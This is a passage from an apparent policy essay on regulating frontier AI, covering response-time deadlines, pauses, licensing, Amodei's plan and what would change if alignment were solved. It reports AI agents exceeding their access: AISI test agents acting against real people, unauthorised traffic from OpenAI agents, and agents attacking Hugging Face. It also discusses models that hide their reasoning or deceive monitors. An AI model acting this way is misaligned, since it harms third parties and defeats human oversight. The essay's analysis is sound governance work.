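| Time to irreversible harm | About 2 years | About 10 minutes |

The recruitment software passes with well over a year to spare. Most of the delay comes from detection, so halving both legal deadlines would save only 11 days. Finding the bias after 30 days, through monthly comparisons of results across the provider's customers, would save 150 days. People can still be harmed even when the software passes. If it wrongly rejected 20 women a day, it would reject 4,640 in 232 days, and they would need compensation or another chance at the job.

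The deadlines are far too slow for the worm. They allow 22 days for the report and the response, more than 3,000 times the ten minutes available. Even under the two-day deadline for incidents involving critical infrastructure, the report and response could take nine days. These deadlines are upper limits, and a provider must begin correcting a dangerous fault at once, but no official can read a report and reach a decision in ten minutes.

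Automatic safeguards inside the company or on the victims' networks have to stop a harm of this kind, so the state has to act in advance. It can require developers to run monitors that halt an agent without waiting for a manager, and supervisors can test those monitors with staged failures. AISI made similar changes after its own agents took sustained action against real people during a cyber evaluation. According to its post *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it paused its riskiest tests until it had tightened controls on internet access and added real-time monitoring.

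Regulators should apply the condition to slow cases as well as typical ones. If companies detect nine failures in ten within a day and the tenth after 60 days, the average delay is about a week, which is misleading if the tenth failure is the one that matters. At OpenAI, engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026, but nobody understood its wider significance until an audit in July. Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to measure and record such delays.

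### When oversight would come too late

Some harms may be both fast and irreversible, and a capable system might hide what it is doing so that nobody detects the problem. In either case, oversight after release would fail, even with better reporting rules. People who expect failures like these want approval before each dangerous step, or a pause.

Part of the case for a pause is Katja Grace's argument, in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), that regulating AI too much would do very little harm compared with regulating it too little. A society that stopped by mistake could start again, and Grace thinks it is unlikely to stay stopped for an extremely long time. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, favors pausing AI research and development as soon as possible. Lifland thinks that making the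 risk very small would take many years of slower development. That is longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement.

AISI's work gives some support to the worry about hidden conduct. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI tracks the properties that make this possible when it tests frontier models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. For example, models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out reasoning that a monitor could read. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that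 oversight matters all the more because nobody has solved alignment. But the decline in monitorability also makes oversight harder to rely on, because problems take longer to detect while more capable models may shorten the time to irreversible harm.

Defenders of standing oversight can reply that approval before release depends on the same kinds of evidence as monitoring afterwards, namely the model's actions and reasoning, so a model that can deceive a monitor may also deceive an evaluator. The monitor may have a better chance of detecting deception, because it can watch for a year while the evaluator has perhaps a few weeks. AISI also found that tests can cause harm before a model is approved.

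The measures that might trigger a refusal are imperfect too. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A company would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it to set a limit. Kaplan notes that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A limit on loss alone could therefore miss abilities gained in that stage.

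Requiring approval can still be useful even though it doesn't give a regulator much more certainty than monitoring. When the evidence is poor, a regulator that only monitors will usually let the system keep running, while one that must approve each step can refuse until the developer produces better evidence. Refusal is the safer default when a harm could become irreversible in minutes, and regulators can use the response-time condition to identify the steps that carry this risk. For example, a developer may need advance permission to give an experimental agent unrestricted internet access, but almost certainly not to change a chatbot's tone.

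Ending a pause, unlike starting one, depends on evidence about particular models. Somebody would have to say which findings justified resuming development, and would face the same measurement problems that regulators have now. Pausing could also do harm. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls it a blunder to halt progress and resume later from a worse position, and Amodei fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. Lifland's answer is to resume as slowly as possible if negotiations with China fail.

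### What each position assumes about alignment

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that governments should concentrate on resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because companies have to reorganise their work before they can use it for anything important. They also doubt that developers can prevent misuse by aligning the model. When someone requests a persuasive email, the model has no information about whether it is for an advertisement or a fraud, so they would rely more on defences outside the model, such as email filters. They see alignment as one safeguard among many and think society can stay in control without solving it completely.

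Resilience helps meet the response-time condition by giving people more time to respond or making the harm reversible. A company with recent backups that the worm can't reach would lose a few days' work instead of all its records. This helps whether the worm came from a misaligned agent or a human attacker. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restricting powerful AI to a few licensed companies, partly because a failure at one of them could then affect everybody.

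The weak point in Narayanan and Kapoor's approach is their expectation that AI will diffuse slowly. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in their developer's test environment, so the attack did not depend on companies adopting them. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that ordinary security precautions would have contained the agents, and that may be true of this attack. But their approach gives a state few ways to deal with a developer that fails to take such precautions before it releases anything.

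Amodei's plan of November 2026 is a hybrid of supervision and licensing. It calls for five things:

- Developers would assess the risks of their models, including those they use only internally.
- Government agencies, or third parties that they license, would test frontier models.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's.
- Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before a new model could help build the next one.
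- A qualified agency would stop models from crossing capability thresholds without matching safety and security measures.

The government could block a training run as well as a release. In *AI: Pacing 2.0*, Parekh (2026) describes the combination of testing and thresholds as close to a licence to train. OpenAI's leaders published a similar proposal for shared limits on the same day, but Parekh points out that it includes no government role or means of enforcement.

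The waiting period is useful because it gives people time to check a model before it speeds up its own replacement. At OpenAI, it took about two months to get from the first sign of trouble to an understanding of it, which suggests how long such a check might need to be. A 60-day wait would barely have covered that, and Anthropic's 14 days would have ended long before. One incident can't establish the right number, but this one favours the longer wait.

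Amodei writes that the risks of AI can never be zero but that the right choices can make them very small. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls this the "operational excellence theory of alignment" and complains that Amodei asserts it without argument. The theory is an optimistic form of the risk-management view. If careful work can't make the risk very small, the plan's embedded evaluators will mostly document a danger that nobody knows how to remove, and the plan's power to block training will matter far more than its other parts.

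David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, attacked the plan as regulatory capture. He argues that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, and that the plan would not work at all for the many small custom models businesses now use. Compliance costs are a real problem, and Anthropic would benefit if rules kept competitors out. But Sacks's objection is strongest against rules that cover every model. A spending threshold like Ball and Ramakrishnan's would exempt almost all small developers, though VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long warned about smaller models.

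Sacks would leave safety to the developers and thinks the fears are turning into a panic, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. This position makes most sense if alignment is an ordinary product-quality problem, which companies will fix because customers don't want products that misbehave. Although customers punish a developer whose coding agent deletes their files, they have much less reason to punish one whose unreleased agents attack somebody else.

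In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that no system reaches the world until a person decides to release it or let it run, and they ask who could refuse. They take no position on whether alignment is solvable. They propose an independent supervisor inside each laboratory with authority to stop training runs above a stated amount of computing power, releases above a stated level of capability, and autonomous agents operating outside a sandbox (a sealed test environment). The laboratories would pay for the supervisors through a common fund, and the person with the authority to stop work would not report to the chief executive.

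Rosenbacke and colleagues would also have laboratories publish how long each new generation took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. A growing gap between the two would be a sign that the laboratory was carrying unfinished checks from one generation into the next. They acknowledge that no particular gap marks the point of danger, because the length of a review does not establish its quality. They therefore want each laboratory to state in advance which checks it must complete before it takes the next step.

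Their scheme could begin without legislation. A laboratory could publish its arrangements at once and later sign a contract giving outsiders the power to stop it. But a laboratory facing an expensive stop could withdraw from the contract or move the work elsewhere, so they conclude that lasting oversight will need a statute. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they would benefit if such reviews spread.

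Their proposal shortens the time to decide, which most plans neglect, but not the time to detect a problem. They acknowledge that it assumes reliable monitoring and shutdown, and AISI's findings make that assumption less safe. A regulator may also fail to use its authority. They point out that the Swiss financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had voiced concerns for years, but never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023.

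### If somebody solves alignment

Suppose researchers found a reliable way to build a frontier model that pursues its intended aims, and to prove that it will keep doing so. The second step of the argument would no longer hold for that property, and neither would the third as long as nobody changed the model. People could then rely on a certificate that the model had this property. The state could drop some of its duties but would have to keep others.

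| Duty | After a reliable solution |
|---|---|
| Waiting periods and limits on training, meant to prevent loss of control | Could end for developers that use the method |
| Supervisors stationed in the company | Could give way to periodic inspections |
| Certification | More valuable, but each developer would still have to show that it used the method correctly |
| Protection of model parameters | Would continue, because a thief could train a stolen copy to do harm |
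| Incident reports and monitoring | Would continue for mistakes, misuse and harmful interactions between systems |
| Power to restrict or withdraw a model | Would continue, for the same reasons |

Several of these duties would remain even if models were well aligned. Alignment is always to somebody's aims, and a model that faithfully does what its user wants will help a fraudster as readily as a doctor. If its developer builds it to refuse harmful requests, someone has to decide which requests count as harmful, and a state may not want to leave that entirely to one company. A well-aligned model can also be wrong. And two models that serve their own users perfectly might still together drive up prices or ruin a shared resource.

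According to VandeHei and Allen, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further in November, warning that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". If they are right, some limits on capability would have to stay as well. A proof that the system would always accept correction from the right people would remove much of the reason for those limits, but it wouldn't ensure that people could give sensible corrections to a system they didn't understand.

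Other developers would also have to adopt a solution. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes three abilities: developing new capabilities safely, evaluating risk, and holding development back when safety requires it. A breakthrough would improve the first at the company that made it. If the method were expensive or slow, competitors might skip it, and the state would still need to find out which ones had and stop them.

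If a company announced that it had solved alignment, governments would first have to decide whether to believe it, and the company might have billions of dollars at stake. Governments could relax their rules in stages, starting with those that are easiest to restore. An agency can reimpose a waiting period with a single order, but it can't retrieve a model's parameters once somebody has stolen them, so security rules should be among the last to go.
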